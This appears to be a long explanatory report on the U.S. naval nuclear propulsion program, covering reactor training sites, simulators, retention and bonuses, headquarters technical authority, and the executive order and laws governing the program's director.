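Some instructors are new graduates who have never been to sea. The Navy keeps them at the training reactors for 24 months to teach later students, and they must then have enough time left in the Navy to serve at least 36 months on a ship. They probably remember well what confused them as students, but they can't describe a real emergency at sea from experience.

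Training on live reactors takes many more staff than classroom teaching. The schools have about 275 instructors for some 2,300 students, or one for every eight. Charleston's training reactors have about 1,800 staff, including 400 civilians from the Naval Nuclear Laboratory. If 3,000 people a year each spend six months there, as the base's briefing says, then about 1,500 are training at any time, and staff outnumber students. (The 3,000 is more than Nuclear Power School graduates in a year, so it presumably includes laboratory civilians and others who didn't come from the school.)

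Headquarters engineers don't operate reactors, but they also go through long training. As Krahn described it in 1996, they spent their first six months taking classes from senior staff, with homework and tests. After six to twelve months at headquarters, they went to the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, which the Bettis laboratory runs. They studied mathematics, nuclear physics, fluid mechanics, materials, statistics, instrumentation and the behavior of neutrons in the core. The school had a small permanent staff, and engineers and scientists from the laboratory did most of the teaching, which kept the course close to current work.

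At the end, the students had to design a naval reactor that met a level of performance set by the school. They did the mechanical design, the heat and flow calculations and the safety analysis. They had to show, for instance, that the reactor would shut down safely even with one control rod stuck outside the core. (Control rods absorb neutrons, and operators insert them to stop the reaction.) They then spent three weeks working shifts at a prototype and two weeks in a shipyard.

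Reactors are designed so rarely that it helps to have each engineer work through a complete student design at the start of their career. A student design has no suppliers, budget or crew, so it can't replace real design work, but young engineers learn from it how a decision about one part of a reactor affects the others.

### The gap at Ballston Spa

Training and qualifying operators requires reactors, and the Program recently had none at one of its two training sites for more than seven years. AP's *Navy's NY nuclear training site reaches milestone* reports that the Navy's training unit at Kesselring, known as Ballston Spa after a nearby village, had trained 50,000 people since the 1950s. That is nearly a third of all the operators in the Program's history.

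The site had two prototypes, S8G (submarine, eighth generation, General Electric) and MARF. Rabbipal (2026), in *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command*, reports that students returned after 7.5 years, once the Program had refueled and overhauled S8G and removed the fuel from MARF. Miller (2024), in *Kesselring Site*, explains that MARF had shut down for good and that the site would continue with a single prototype. The Program was therefore retiring one reactor while the other was out of service for its overhaul. Three 24-week classes had graduated by February 2026, so student training must have stopped by about early 2018.

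The Program had prepared for this by expanding its Charleston site. Joint Base Charleston's *Groundbreaking ceremony held at NPTU*, from February 2015, says the unit served more than 1,400 students a year and expected to serve more than 3,000 by 2020. AP had earlier reported about 1,200 students at each site, presumably per year. On those figures, Charleston would gain more places than New York lost.

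Burns & McDonnell's *NPTU Campus Facilities Expansion & Modernization*, a page by the firm that designed the buildings, says that major construction finished in 2021. That was about three years after Ballston Spa stopped taking students, and any shortage of training places would have been worst in those years. At 1,200 students a year, Ballston Spa would have trained about 9,000 people during the whole gap in its training. Most of them presumably trained in Charleston instead, so they were not all lost as operators.

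The clearer drawback was the loss of a backup site. For more than seven years, Charleston was the only place the Navy could train new operators on a live reactor. Charleston is on the Atlantic coast, where a hurricane could have interrupted training. The site already runs around the clock every day of the year, so it couldn't have made up the lost time by adding shifts. It was also switching from the older S5W plant to the S6G (Joint Base Charleston, *Naval Nuclear Power Training Unit Charleston Celebrates Major Program Milestones*, 2024).

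Before students could return to Ballston Spa, the unit had to be certified to train them. Rabbipal doesn't describe what the certification involved, but says the unit then graduated three classes on time, with over 200 new operators in all. It could do this partly because some experienced people had never left. The outgoing commander, Captain James Diefenderfer, had trained at the site as a student and later taught there, and Houston said at the ceremony that civilians who had trained Diefenderfer were still working at the site. Sailors change jobs every few years, so civilian staff are probably the main reason the unit could still teach after seven years without students.

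This is a Navy account of a ceremony honoring a departing commander, and graduating on time is weak evidence of how much the students learned. A better test will be how quickly they qualify on their ships, and how many fail. The unit is also still small. If it starts a class of about 70 every eight weeks, the interval Nuclear Power School uses, it would graduate about 450 students a year, well below its old figure.

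The Program now appears to have three live reactors for training new operators, two on moored training ships and the S8G prototype at Ballston Spa. Ballston Spa has no second prototype, so student training there will stop again during S8G's next long overhaul.

### Simulators or live reactors

More simulators would greatly reduce this problem, since they never need refueling. The Program already uses them, including large ones that reproduce a submarine's engine room, but only to supplement training on a reactor. Every operator still has to qualify on a live plant before going to sea. Krahn says Naval Reactors firmly believed that only a live plant could expose trainees to the same behavior and risks they would face at sea.

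That may be about to change, because the Navy hired a builder for a new simulation facility in Charleston on 18 August 2026 (Hamlin, 2026, *NAVFAC Southeast Awards $264 Million Contract for Nuclear Power Training Facility Expansion*). According to the base's briefing, the full investment is $338 million and the first class is expected in the mid-2030s. Burns & McDonnell, which is designing the facility, says it will hold four large simulators and is part of a long-range plan to move to "an all-simulation nuclear training program". The Navy's own briefing does not say that training will become all-simulation. It says the existing facilities will stay in use, which could mean the moored training ships or only the classrooms.

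Simulators have advantages besides keeping the schools open. Instructors can stage accidents that would damage a real reactor or endanger the people around it, and they can repeat the same fault until every student has handled it. They can also pause an exercise to ask a student to explain what is happening. On a live reactor, they have to wait for the right conditions and need a full crew to keep the reactor safe while students learn.

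A simulator can only reproduce behavior that its designers know about and choose to include. A real plant has leaking valves and worn instruments, and students who help maintain it learn to recognize them. They also learn to work near a reactor that could hurt someone if they make a mistake. It's hard to say how much this experience contributes to an operator's skill or sense of responsibility. Krahn reports that the Program believes in its value but gives no measurements.

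If training used only simulators, new operators would stand their first watch on a live reactor aboard a warship. The ship's crew would have to supervise them more closely and perhaps for longer, so some of the training would move from Charleston to the fleet. Before giving up its training reactors, the Program could measure the effect by sending some students through the simulators and others through the moored training ships, then comparing how long each group takes to qualify at sea and how many fail.

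## Keeping enough experienced people

Training gives the fleet new operators, but a submarine's chief engineer also needs years of experience at sea. The Program is a closed career system, in which the Navy fills nearly all senior nuclear posts with people who worked their way up from the bottom. (Carrier captains, who come from aviation, are the main exception.) The Navy can't replace a senior engineer by hiring one from a competitor, as most employers can, because no other American organization runs warship reactors. If too many people leave before they reach ten years' experience, better recruiting today won't fill the gap for another decade.

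### How many recruits a senior post needs

A planner can estimate the intake with a simple formula, which would work for AI evaluators as well as for reactor officers:

Recruits per year = yearly vacancies ÷ (share who stay long enough × share who pass the school)

Suppose a navy has 100 posts that each require ten years' experience, and each person holds a post for three years, so about 33 posts become vacant each year. If 10% of the people serving leave every year, about 35% of those who finish school will still be serving ten years later. If 10% of recruits also fail the school, about 31% of recruits will be available for these posts, so the navy needs about 106 recruits a year to fill the 33 vacancies.

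| People who leave each year | Still serving after ten years | Recruits needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 62 |
| 10% | 35% | 106 |
| 15% | 20% | 188 |
| 20% | 11% | 345 |

Losses compound, so a small change in the leaving rate has a large effect on how many recruits the navy needs. At a 15% yearly loss, cutting that rate by one percentage point would reduce the number needed by about 21 a year, compared with about 10 from halving the school's failure rate.

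These are minimum figures, because they assume that everyone who stays ten years is fit for the job and wants it. A navy that wants two candidates for each vacancy needs twice as many recruits. If only 64% of recruits completed training, as in the CNA study's 2010–2014 group, the navy in the example would need about 149 recruits a year even if just 10% of its people left each year.

The formula also doesn't show how slowly a shortage develops. Suppose the navy is recruiting 106 people a year when its yearly loss rises from 10% to 15%. A year later, 31 or 32 people reach the ten-year mark instead of 33, and hardly anyone notices. After five years the number is 25, and after ten it is 19. Raising the intake to 188 in the first year would have prevented the shortage in year ten but not the earlier ones. With 19 people reaching the ten-year mark each year, the navy could keep all 100 posts filled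 only if each person stayed in the post for more than five years instead of three.

### How many actually stay

The Navy makes a similar calculation for its surface warfare officers, most of whom serve on ships without reactors. According to the U.S. Navy's *Surface Warfare Junior Officer Retention Playbook* (2025), about 900 enter each year so that about 300 remain to become department heads by their eighth year of service. That is an average loss of about 13% a year. The Navy puts the cost of each junior officer who leaves at more than $900,000 and calls the current year-to-year swings in retention unsustainable.

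The submarine force has carried extra junior officers too. A speaker in an undated talk, archived by the Naval Submarine League, reported an average of 11.5 junior officers per submarine, although the Navy had planned for nine. Extra officers give the Navy more candidates for senior posts later. But each submarine has only one reactor, so each officer presumably gets fewer turns at running it.

Retention rates for nuclear sailors can overstate how many stay in the Navy long-term. In *The U.S. Navy Has a Nuclear Workforce Problem*, Barrientos says the rate is in the mid-eighties for some nuclear electrical jobs. He was the reactor officer of the carrier *Carl Vinson*, in charge of 30 officers and some 500 enlisted sailors, and wrote the article as a military fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He explains that sailors spend about two years in training and then four and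 a half on their first ship, a total that is longer than their first enlistment. Many extend just long enough to finish the tour and then leave. If the Navy counts those extensions as retention, the rate includes sailors who will soon leave.

Barrientos gives the first enlistment as five years, but the Navy's 2022 rules require six years of active service from nuclear recruits. His argument works with either number, because training and the first tour together take about six and a half years. The share of sailors who start a second sea tour would be a more useful measure, since they are the ones who can supervise newcomers.

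Navy-wide targets can mislead in a similar way. The service met more than 99% of its reenlistment goals in 2025 but still had gaps in important jobs, particularly the most senior enlisted ones, according to Military Times' *Navy may shorten some at-sea tours to aid retention* (2026). Both can easily be true in a closed system, because the number of candidates for the top enlisted jobs depends on how many sailors chose to stay over the past two decades, not just this year.

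Navies can also reduce the number of posts. Barrientos says the newer carrier *Gerald R. Ford* needs about 100 fewer nuclear-trained people than a *Nimitz*-class carrier. That is nearly a fifth of a department the size of his. But such reductions come only with a new class of ship, and the older carriers will need their full crews for decades.

### Paying people to stay

The Navy pays nuclear sailors extra from the day they join. In early 2026 the enlistment bonus was $30,000, plus $10,000 for anyone who volunteered for submarines, according to the unofficial guide NavyCS. They also receive special duty pay, and the Program says they typically advance quickly.

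The biggest enlisted bonuses come later in a sailor's career. The U.S. Navy's *Tiered Multiples for Nuclear Trained Sailors in Zone B Selective Reenlistment Bonus* covers a group of sailors in roughly their sixth to tenth years of service. To calculate the bonus, the Navy multiplies a sailor's monthly basic pay by the number of extra years they sign for, then by a set number, which is 10.5 for this group. A sailor with basic pay of $4,000 a month who signed for four more years would be due $168,000, but the rules cap the bonus at $40,000 a year and $160,000 a contract. When the Navy issued this message, its personnel software couldn't yet process limits that high.

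Officers get a continuation bonus for agreeing to serve longer. The U.S. Navy's *Change to Nuclear Officer Bonus and Incentive Pay Rates* raised it to $50,000 a year for most nuclear-trained submarine and surface officers from 3 February 2025. According to a Navy newsletter on DVIDS, the military's media service, program managers and officers in major commands get $60,000 a year on two-year contracts, and officers may renegotiate their contracts.

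The U.S. Navy was already using bonuses to address this problem in 2014, when its *Change Two to OPNAVINST 7220.11D Nuclear Officer Incentive Pay* revised the rates for nuclear-trained officers and gave declining retention as the reason. The Navy therefore has to treat these bonuses as a permanent cost. It also depends on Congress to renew the legal authority for them, which ends on 31 December 2026, according to a table from DFAS, the Defense Department's payroll service.

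Bonuses are an expensive way to keep officers because the Navy also pays everyone who would have stayed anyway. Suppose 100 officers reach the end of their obligation and 50 plan to stay. A bonus of $50,000 a year for four years persuades 10 more. The Navy then pays 60 officers $200,000 each, which is $12 million in total, or $1.2 million for each officer it gained. That is more than the Navy's $900,000 estimate of the cost of losing a surface officer, though that estimate doesn't appear to include any reactor training. The bonus could still be worth paying, because the Navy has no other way to get an officer with eight years' nuclear experience.

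The money may still fall short of what civilian employers offer. Barrientos gives the example of an electronics technician in San Diego with three years' service and no dependents, who earns about $6,000 a month. A four-year reenlistment could add as much as $2,500 a month, for a total of $102,000 a year. He puts starting salaries in equivalent civilian nuclear jobs at $120,000 to $150,000. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the $6,000 presumably includes a tax-free housing allowance. The higher bonus tier would also raise the total to about $112,000, and sailors far enough into their careers to qualify for it would have higher basic pay too. Even if the pay were equal, though, civilian workers would still have the advantage of going home after work.

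Experienced people can leave for data centers as well as civilian reactors. Data centers need staff who can keep electrical and cooling equipment running around the clock, which is close to what many nuclear electricians and mechanics already do. These employers don't have to train anyone for 20 months first, so they can offer some of the savings as salary.

### A separate route to promotion

Promotion is the other main way to reward people for staying. The Navy recently changed how it promotes many enlisted sailors, but its guidance excludes nuclear sailors from the new system, called billet-based advancement. Under this system, sailors compete for a particular job (a billet) at the next paygrade and are promoted when they arrive to do it. They can apply for up to six jobs at a time, ten times a year, according to Military Times' *Navy's billet-based advancement shift leaves nuclear sailors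 on separate path* (2026). A commanding officer can also nominate someone already aboard for a vacancy at the next paygrade. Fourteen trades, including electricians and machinists, have fully moved to this system.

Nuclear sailors keep their existing promotion process, which includes a special route for top performers, the Nuclear Meritorious Advancement Program. The U.S. Navy's *Calendar Year 2026 Nuclear Meritorious Advancement Program* (2026), issued on 19 August, sets out how it works this year:

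1. The Navy office that manages nuclear personnel gives each type commander (the admiral responsible for one kind of force, such as submarines) a quota of promotions to paygrades E-5 and E-6, in the middle of the enlisted scale.
2. Commanding officers nominate sailors by 15 September. They can nominate as many as they like, but they have to rank each one against the other sailors aboard.
3. Boards choose among the nominees by 9 October.

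Sailors seeking promotion to E-6 must have held their current grade since 1 July 2024 or earlier, and the Navy allows no waivers. Sailors in the billet-based system have no minimum wait at E-4 or E-5. DVIDS (2026) reported in January that ordinary meritorious advancement was open only at E-4, so nuclear sailors have kept an opportunity at higher grades that most others have lost.

The Navy gave little explanation for the separate route. A spokesperson told Military Times that both programs reward merit but have different functions, requirements and candidate pools. By the time the article was published, the Navy hadn't said why it had left nuclear sailors out, or whether it tracks how many people stay after promotion under either system.

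One possible reason is that this program can promote nuclear sailors without requiring them to change jobs. A ship can reward a good reactor operator and keep them at the same watchstation, whereas an operator who moved to another ship for a promotion would have to qualify again. Another may be that central quotas let the Navy control how many senior nuclear sailors it has, which is useful when it can't hire replacements. Both reasons are guesses. An obvious weakness of the nomination system is that it depends on each captain's opinion, and a sailor whose captain overlooks them can't apply elsewhere.

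The Navy has had success letting its most senior enlisted sailors choose their jobs. After it opened a job marketplace for master chief petty officers in 2023, the share of master chief jobs that were filled rose from a historic average of 40% to 92% in three years, according to Military Times. The marketplace couldn't create experienced sailors, so it must have led existing ones to take jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. Nuclear sailors might respond the same way, at least for shore jobs where requalifying is less of a problem.

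### Workload and the decision to leave

Every vacancy adds work for the people who remain. A watchstation at sea needs a qualified operator day and night. If three people share it, each stands watch for eight hours a day, or 56 hours a week. If one leaves without a replacement, the other two each stand watch for 12 hours a day, or 84 hours a week. They have to fit maintenance, drills, meals and sleep into the other 12 hours. That gives them a good reason to leave at the next opportunity, and each departure makes the shortage worse.

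The Navy recognizes this cycle among surface officers. Its playbook warns that shortages lead to longer sea tours and shorter periods ashore, and that these in turn put retention at risk. It also lists the main reasons junior officers choose to leave:

- bad experiences, such as poor leadership or a stalled career;
- attractive civilian jobs;
- family plans that conflict with sea duty;
- a lack of purpose and camaraderie.

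Barrientos describes similar pressures in the nuclear fleet. He says long hours, isolation and the need for constant vigilance wear people down mentally and physically, often to the point of burnout. Deployments can mean eight to ten months with a slow internet connection. But he gives no figures for sleep, illness or burnout, so we can't tell from his account whether nuclear sailors have worse mental health than others in the Navy.

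Barrientos says he made a point of getting to know everyone in his department, and an overwhelming majority told him that, apart from wanting to serve, they had joined to further their education and careers. Sailors may have been more willing to tell the head of their department about their ambitions than to complain about their hours. But if he is right, better conditions would keep only some of them, because many had planned from the start to leave for civilian careers.

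As one remedy, Barrientos wants the Navy to help officers earn a professional engineering license after Nuclear Power School and to give enlisted sailors a standard path to their own licenses. These benefits would attract ambitious recruits and give them a reason to stay until they qualified, but would also make it easier to leave afterward. The Navy could require extra years of service in return, as it does with bonuses, but that would only postpone the decision to stay or leave.

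His suggestion of more nuclear jobs ashore has a clearer benefit, because it would give experienced people a rest from sea duty while keeping them in the program. He also criticizes the "up-or-out" rule, under which sailors who don't keep getting promoted eventually have to leave. The rule opens up promotions for younger people, but it pushes out good operators who would happily stay in their current jobs.

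The Navy is considering shorter sea tours for some sailors, which would help with workload but create more vacancies to fill. In the earlier example, cutting the tour from three years to two and a half would raise the number of vacancies from 33 to 40 a year, and the navy would need about 127 recruits instead of 106. The change would break even only if it cut the yearly loss from 10% to about 8.3%. That seems possible, but the extra vacancies would appear immediately, while the benefit would take years.

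Commanding officers can also influence who stays, and not always fairly. One officer quoted in the Navy's playbook gives more responsibility to junior officers who have signed up to become department heads, and tells the crew that the ship's leaders owe these officers more mentoring than the others. This rewards commitment, but undecided officers who get less attention from the captain may well decide to leave. In surveys reported in the playbook, about half of male surface officers and 37% of female ones were unsure about their careers or planned to leave.

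### Long careers ashore

The fleet can manage with high turnover because its schools produce thousands of new operators a year and its reactors are already built. Headquarters and the laboratories need people who stay long enough to remember why engineers made a decision 20 years ago.

At first, the Navy's practice of moving engineering officers to a new job every few years made it harder for the program to keep experienced people. The practice was reasonable for most of the Navy, since someone who has repaired ships will probably design better ones. But as Krahn explains, it led some of Rickover's engineers to resign their commissions and stay on as civilians.

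These officers already wanted to keep working on reactors, but the Navy's promotion system held back officers who did, a problem bonuses couldn't have solved. The civilian jobs solved it by letting them work on reactors for decades without being ordered to move, though they had to give up their naval careers.

Long careers greatly reduce the need for recruits. If people stay in their posts for 25 years on average, four of every 100 posts fall vacant each year, compared with 33 on three-year tours. The Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which have nearly 8,000 staff, would need to replace about 320 people a year if careers there averaged 25 years and about 800 if they averaged ten. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, because Houston's "career-for-life model" describes the Program's aim rather than how many people actually stay.

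Low turnover has its own risks. A poor engineer at headquarters could stay for 30 years, whereas someone poorly chosen for a fleet post moves on after three, which helps explain why Rickover took such care over interviews. People hired together also tend to retire together. The graduates whom Rickover started recruiting in 1957, at about 22, would have begun turning 60 in 1995. If headquarters stopped hiring for five years to save money, it would be short of engineers in that age group for the next three decades. The safest approach is to hire a few people every year, even when there isn't quite enough work for them.

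Some headquarters work still depends on officers who rotate. Until 1 October 2026, U.S. Navy rules let the service consider officers in certain nuclear jobs, including some at Naval Reactors field offices, for early "spot" promotions to lieutenant. The Navy presumably had trouble filling these jobs, since it wouldn't otherwise need to offer a higher rank.

The civilian side can also recover some of the experience that the fleet loses. When a sailor leaves after one tour and joins a laboratory, or a shipyard that is short of skilled workers, the Program keeps that sailor's experience. Fleet retention figures therefore overstate the Program's loss of nuclear knowledge, though they still matter to a captain who needs a qualified supervisor.

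Keeping engineers for decades is only useful if they remain good at engineering. Krahn says Naval Reactors wants its own staff to be as capable as its contractors' best engineers. Otherwise, he argues, headquarters would have to rely on whatever the contractors proposed and couldn't spot weaknesses in their work or force them to correct it.

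## Giving headquarters technical authority and legal protection

Naval Reactors needs such capable engineers because its headquarters engineers decide technical questions themselves, a practice called technical direction. Krahn contrasts this with "management oversight", the Department of Energy's approach to its other contractors. For a weld in a reactor's piping, an official doing management oversight might check that the contractor has a welding procedure, trains its welders and is on schedule. An engineer doing technical direction also decides whether the procedure will produce a sound weld, and can order the contractor to change it.

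### What headquarters decides and what it leaves to others

NASA (2003) gives the fullest outside description of this system. NASA sent a team to study the Navy's submarine programs and published its findings on Naval Reactors five months after losing the space shuttle *Columbia*. The team learned much of what it reports from a few meetings with Naval Reactors staff, and Naval Reactors' own head of reactor safety signed the report to confirm that the description was accurate. The report is therefore good evidence of how headquarters intends to work, but weaker evidence of how well it works in practice.

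In 2003 headquarters had about 380 people in Washington, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in its field offices. The Bettis and Knolls laboratories together had about 5,500 people, or 18 for every headquarters engineer in Washington. Headquarters had too few people to check all of the laboratories' work. Its engineers set the requirements, reviewed the laboratories' recommendations and approved the final design, but they didn't normally go through the calculations in depth. When they wanted a detailed check, they could ask one laboratory to review the other's work.

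The two laboratories also share the work on a new reactor. Headquarters sends both the basic requirements, such as which pumps and valves need a backup, and then chooses one laboratory to lead. The other designs some of the components and reviews the leader's work, and the final design combines ideas from both. This gives headquarters a second expert opinion without employing a second set of experts. Different companies ran the laboratories in 2003, but Fluor now runs both. The reviews could be gentler now that engineers at Knolls and Bettis are criticizing people in their own company.

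The contracts are meant to keep financial interests from influencing technical arguments. Naval Reactors pays the laboratory contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they earn nothing extra by finishing early or by talking headquarters into a cheaper design. They also have little financial reason to save money. Most of the 30 to 35 critical suppliers have fixed-price contracts, and many depend on the nuclear Navy for much of their business.

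Krahn says that headquarters awards most contracts without competition, after tough negotiation, and that contractors rarely make major personnel changes without discussing them with it first. Headquarters itself sets the selection and training standards for safety-critical jobs, such as shipyard test engineers. Long relationships with contractors help both sides keep their experts, but headquarters would have trouble replacing a contractor that let its standards slip.

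### Earning the right to sign

New headquarters engineers can't give orders to a laboratory until they earn what the Program calls signature authority, which is permission to approve proposals on behalf of Naval Reactors. Higher levels of signature authority cover more important decisions. One signature can change how crews operate their reactors throughout the fleet, so Krahn argues that the people who sign should be as qualified for their work as the operators are for theirs.

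To decide which junior engineers are ready, senior engineers give them technical assignments, examine them on the principles involved, and ask how their decisions would affect the ships. Krahn says senior engineers value common sense almost as highly as technical background. The first two to five years are in effect a trial period. NASA describes a five-year commitment, after which headquarters lets the best engineers choose between staying as naval officers and becoming civil servants. Engineers who later run into trouble get help, and if that fails, they move to an easier job or leave.

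Engineers earn signature authority much as operators qualify for a watchstation, by taking on responsibility in small steps and showing knowledge before each one. In many organizations the right to approve work comes with a job title, so a newly appointed manager can approve work they don't understand. Krahn doesn't say how many engineers fail to earn signature authority, so it's hard to judge how strict the reviews are.

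Engineers who can sign are also close to the top. In 2003 the director had 25 section heads at headquarters, with no more than two technical levels below them. Including the heads of field offices and the main contractors, about 40 people reported directly to him. Every manager had technical training, even the head of public communications. This flat structure helps bad news reach the director quickly, but 40 people are a lot to supervise, and the structure only works if the director can follow the engineering.

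### Engineers in the field

Headquarters engineers in Washington can't see what happens on a shipyard's night shift, so Naval Reactors keeps a field office at each laboratory, shipyard and training site. In 2003 each laboratory's office had about 70 people, and each shipyard's had six to 20. Most of the staff in the shipyard offices were former enlisted nuclear operators who had become officers, so they knew the work they were watching.

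The head of a field office, the field representative, is an experienced headquarters engineer. Krahn describes how Naval Reactors prepares one:

1. The candidate needs an outstanding record in one specialty and an interest in the wider program.
2. The candidate spends time with all the important divisions at headquarters.
3. The candidate works for one or two years as an assistant in a field office, studying the site and taking written and oral examinations.
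4. The current field representative decides whether to recommend the candidate to headquarters for an office of their own.

Field staff at a shipyard usually arrive unannounced, on any of the three daily shifts. They can stop an unsafe operation immediately. For lesser problems they write a deficiency report, and at the laboratories the responsible manager has a week to reply with a plan to fix the problem. Headquarters also uses the Defense Department's contract inspectors at important suppliers, but it picks them individually and gives them technical instructions itself.

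The field offices also report to the director. Rickover's representatives there sent him weekly letters that only he read, and they were called spies for it. By 2003 they wrote every two weeks and also had to discuss any problem they reported with the headquarters engineer responsible for it. This made the letters less like spying, and the engineer who could solve the problem also heard about it.

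The director gets similar letters from the contractors' general managers, many of their senior staff, and the captains of nuclear ships. A laboratory manager who leaves out an embarrassing problem risks the field office mentioning it. This overlap is probably more useful than any single letter, because no one person can control what the director hears.

Field representatives serve for a limited time and then return to headquarters, often to a senior job. Krahn says most top managers had worked in the field. Rotation should also make it harder for a shipyard to win over the representative watching it, because that person's next promotion depends on headquarters. But each new representative has to learn the site.

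### How a disagreement reaches the director

Suppose a laboratory wants to use a different alloy in a valve. NASA describes a procedure for such proposals, which would work roughly like this:

1. The laboratory writes its recommendation without first asking headquarters what answer it wants. If any of its own engineers disagree, the letter has to include their view and explain why the laboratory didn't follow it. Disagreements about reactor safety also have to go to the laboratory's general manager.
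2. The headquarters engineer responsible for the valve asks other specialists for comments, then decides how to respond.
3. The engineer writes the reply and circulates it inside headquarters before sending it. The sections for fluid systems, materials and reactor safety might all have to agree, along with the project officer for the affected ships. The director gets a copy on pink paper and can put the letter on hold.
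4. Each reviewer considers whether the change works in their own field and whether it makes sense overall.
5. If the reviewers and the author can't settle an objection, their section heads try. If that fails too, those who still object write a formal dissent.
6. The director discusses the proposal and the dissent with them, then makes a decision or asks for more analysis.

If the reply changes substantially, its author has to go back to everyone who had already agreed to it. The laboratory can still object after it receives the final letter. Staff can't approve anything by email, and they must put any official telephone conversation in writing. The procedure is much shorter in an emergency. Krahn says a ship as far away as Guam can telephone headquarters and get an immediate answer, with written confirmation within 24 hours.

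The procedure lets the director see every letter, but he can't study them all. If each of the 300 engineers wrote one letter a week, he would get 60 pink copies every working day. He relies on the written dissents and his own experience to decide which to study.

A right to dissent also does little if people are afraid to use it. Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, told NASA that he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Managers were supposed to question a proposal even when everyone agreed with it. Since 1996 the Knolls laboratory had also run a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The seminar taught more than 5,000 of the Program's staff to seek out minority opinions. But NASA gives no figures for how many dissents reached the director or how often he agreed with one, which would be the best evidence of whether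 the system worked.

Headquarters encourages engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record a technical decision and the reasons for it. An engineer who wants to change a valve in 2040 can then find out what the original designers were worried about, even if they have all retired. The Program also names experts in processes such as welding and heat treatment to advise staff at every site, and one laboratory planned to film lectures by experts close to retirement.

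### Who can trade safety against cost

NASA's comparison of Naval Reactors with the space shuttle program shows why it matters who makes the final decision. The shuttle's program manager could weigh a technical risk against cost and schedule. The directors of engineering and safety could advise him and appeal to his superiors, but they couldn't veto his decision. At Naval Reactors, the head of the technical section responsible for the equipment leads the decision, and the project officer who manages the ship's schedule is one of several people who have to agree.

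The rest of the Navy's submarine program separated technical authority from program management more strictly. Its program managers could choose only among options that the chief engineer's directorate, a different part of the Navy, had already judged technically acceptable. Naval Reactors has no such outside engineer, and NASA considered it closer to the shuttle program in this respect because both settled nearly all their disputes within their own chain of command.

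Even the reactor safety section at headquarters has only an equal say with the other sections, with no special veto. Its head is not responsible for any ship's budget or schedule. Naval Reactors argues that a safety department with the final say would encourage everyone else to leave safety to it. The argument makes sense, but under this arrangement nobody inside headquarters could overrule a director who started to care more about schedules than safety. The choice of director and the director's freedom from outside pressure therefore matter a great deal.

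### Rickover's two posts

For the first three decades, that freedom depended on Rickover. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and could use his responsibilities in one to resist demands from the other. This is largely how he kept control of officer selection in 1963.

The two posts also helped Rickover when the Commission was the obstacle. At the end of 1947 it had decided to centralize reactor development at its Argonne laboratory in Illinois, which started a long struggle with the Navy over who would lead the work. From February 1949 Rickover could press the Navy's case from inside the Commission. By early 1952 Westinghouse had taken over nearly all of Argonne's naval reactor duties, according to the *History of Naval Reactors* by the Naval Reactors Historical Association (NR-HA), an alumni group.

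Congress was Rickover's third source of power. Edward Beach, in his foreword to Duncan's book, describes Rickover as domineering toward the Navy and industry but always deferential to members of Congress, who had saved his career in 1953. None of these advantages would automatically pass to the next director, who could inherit the two posts but would have to earn support in Congress.

Rickover also made sure that nobody was ready to succeed him. Beach says Rickover wanted to stay in charge for the rest of his life, and got rid of each possible successor as soon as he spotted one. As he grew older he became more irascible and unpredictable, and took no account of his failing powers. The Navy had given up fighting him and was waiting for him to retire or die. The Program had its first change of director when the Secretary of the Navy finally removed him at 82.

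### The executive order of 1982

Rickover's retirement took effect on 31 January 1982. President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 the next day, to preserve the Program's "basic structure, policies, and practices". The text, published by the Reagan Library (1982), has ten short sections. Its main provisions are:

- The same person directs the Program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy.
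- The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and can be a civilian or a naval officer, including a retired one.
- The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years. The Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy can shorten or extend it only if they both agree.
- A naval officer who becomes director receives a nomination for the rank of full admiral.
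- The director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, and has direct access to both secretaries.
- The director is responsible for naval reactors from research to disposal, for setting and enforcing their safety standards, and for agreeing to the selection and assignment of the people who operate them.

Much of this put Rickover's existing practice in writing. The eight-year term was a change, because it gave the director a secure period in office and a date to leave. NASA called it the longest fixed term in the US military. It always covers two presidential elections, and it is at least twice as long as the three- or four-year postings that Rickover thought too short to learn nuclear work. NR-HA says the post on the Chief of Naval Operations' staff was also new and that Rickover never held it.

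The requirement for technical experience may be the most important provision. The order doesn't specify how much experience is enough or who should judge it, but in practice almost everyone who qualifies has worked in the Program. This makes it hard for a president to appoint a political ally who knows nothing about reactors. It also rules out nearly every outsider who might question the Program's habits.

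The two secretaries can remove a director without giving a reason, but they must both agree. This protects a director who quarrels with one department, but probably not one opposed by a determined president, who could tell both secretaries to agree to the removal.

### The laws that preserved it

An executive order is weak protection by itself because any later president can cancel it. Congress dealt with this in 1984 by passing a law providing that the order's provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law", so only Congress could change them after that. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* and the later version in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) show that the wording has changed little since.

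| Date | Law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1984 | Public Law 98-525 | Kept the order in force until Congress changes it |
| 5 October 1999 | Public Law 106-65 | Moved the Energy Department side of Naval Reactors into a new agency and kept the rest of the order |
| 24 November 2003 | Public Law 108-136 | Moved the 1984 sentence to another part of the law without changing its effect |
| 18 December 2025 | Public Law 119-60 | Restated the sentence, in the same words, at 10 U.S.C. 6102 |

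Only the 1999 law made a substantial change. Under the original order, the director reported to the Secretary of Energy through an assistant secretary responsible for nuclear energy. The 1999 law created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-independent agency within the department that also runs the nuclear weapons program, and made the director a deputy administrator of it, with the same responsibilities as before. The law specified that the order otherwise remained in full force.

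The December 2025 law moves the sentence from Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defense generally, to Title 10, which covers the armed forces. The move doesn't change the director's powers, term or qualifications.

These laws force anyone who wants to break up the Program to make their case openly in Congress, where the Program has had supporters since the 1950s. But they don't guarantee its budget or ensure that its director is good at the job, and Congress could still change the director's powers with a paragraph in any defense bill.

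### How long directors have stayed

The list of directors published by NR-HA gives a simple test of the eight-year term.

| Director | Years in office | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Hyman Rickover | 1948–1982 | 33 years |
| Kinnaird McKee | 1982–1988 | 6 years |
| Bruce DeMars | 1988–1996 | 8 years |
| Frank Bowman | 1996–2004 | 8 years |
| Kirkland Donald | 2004–2012 | 8 years |
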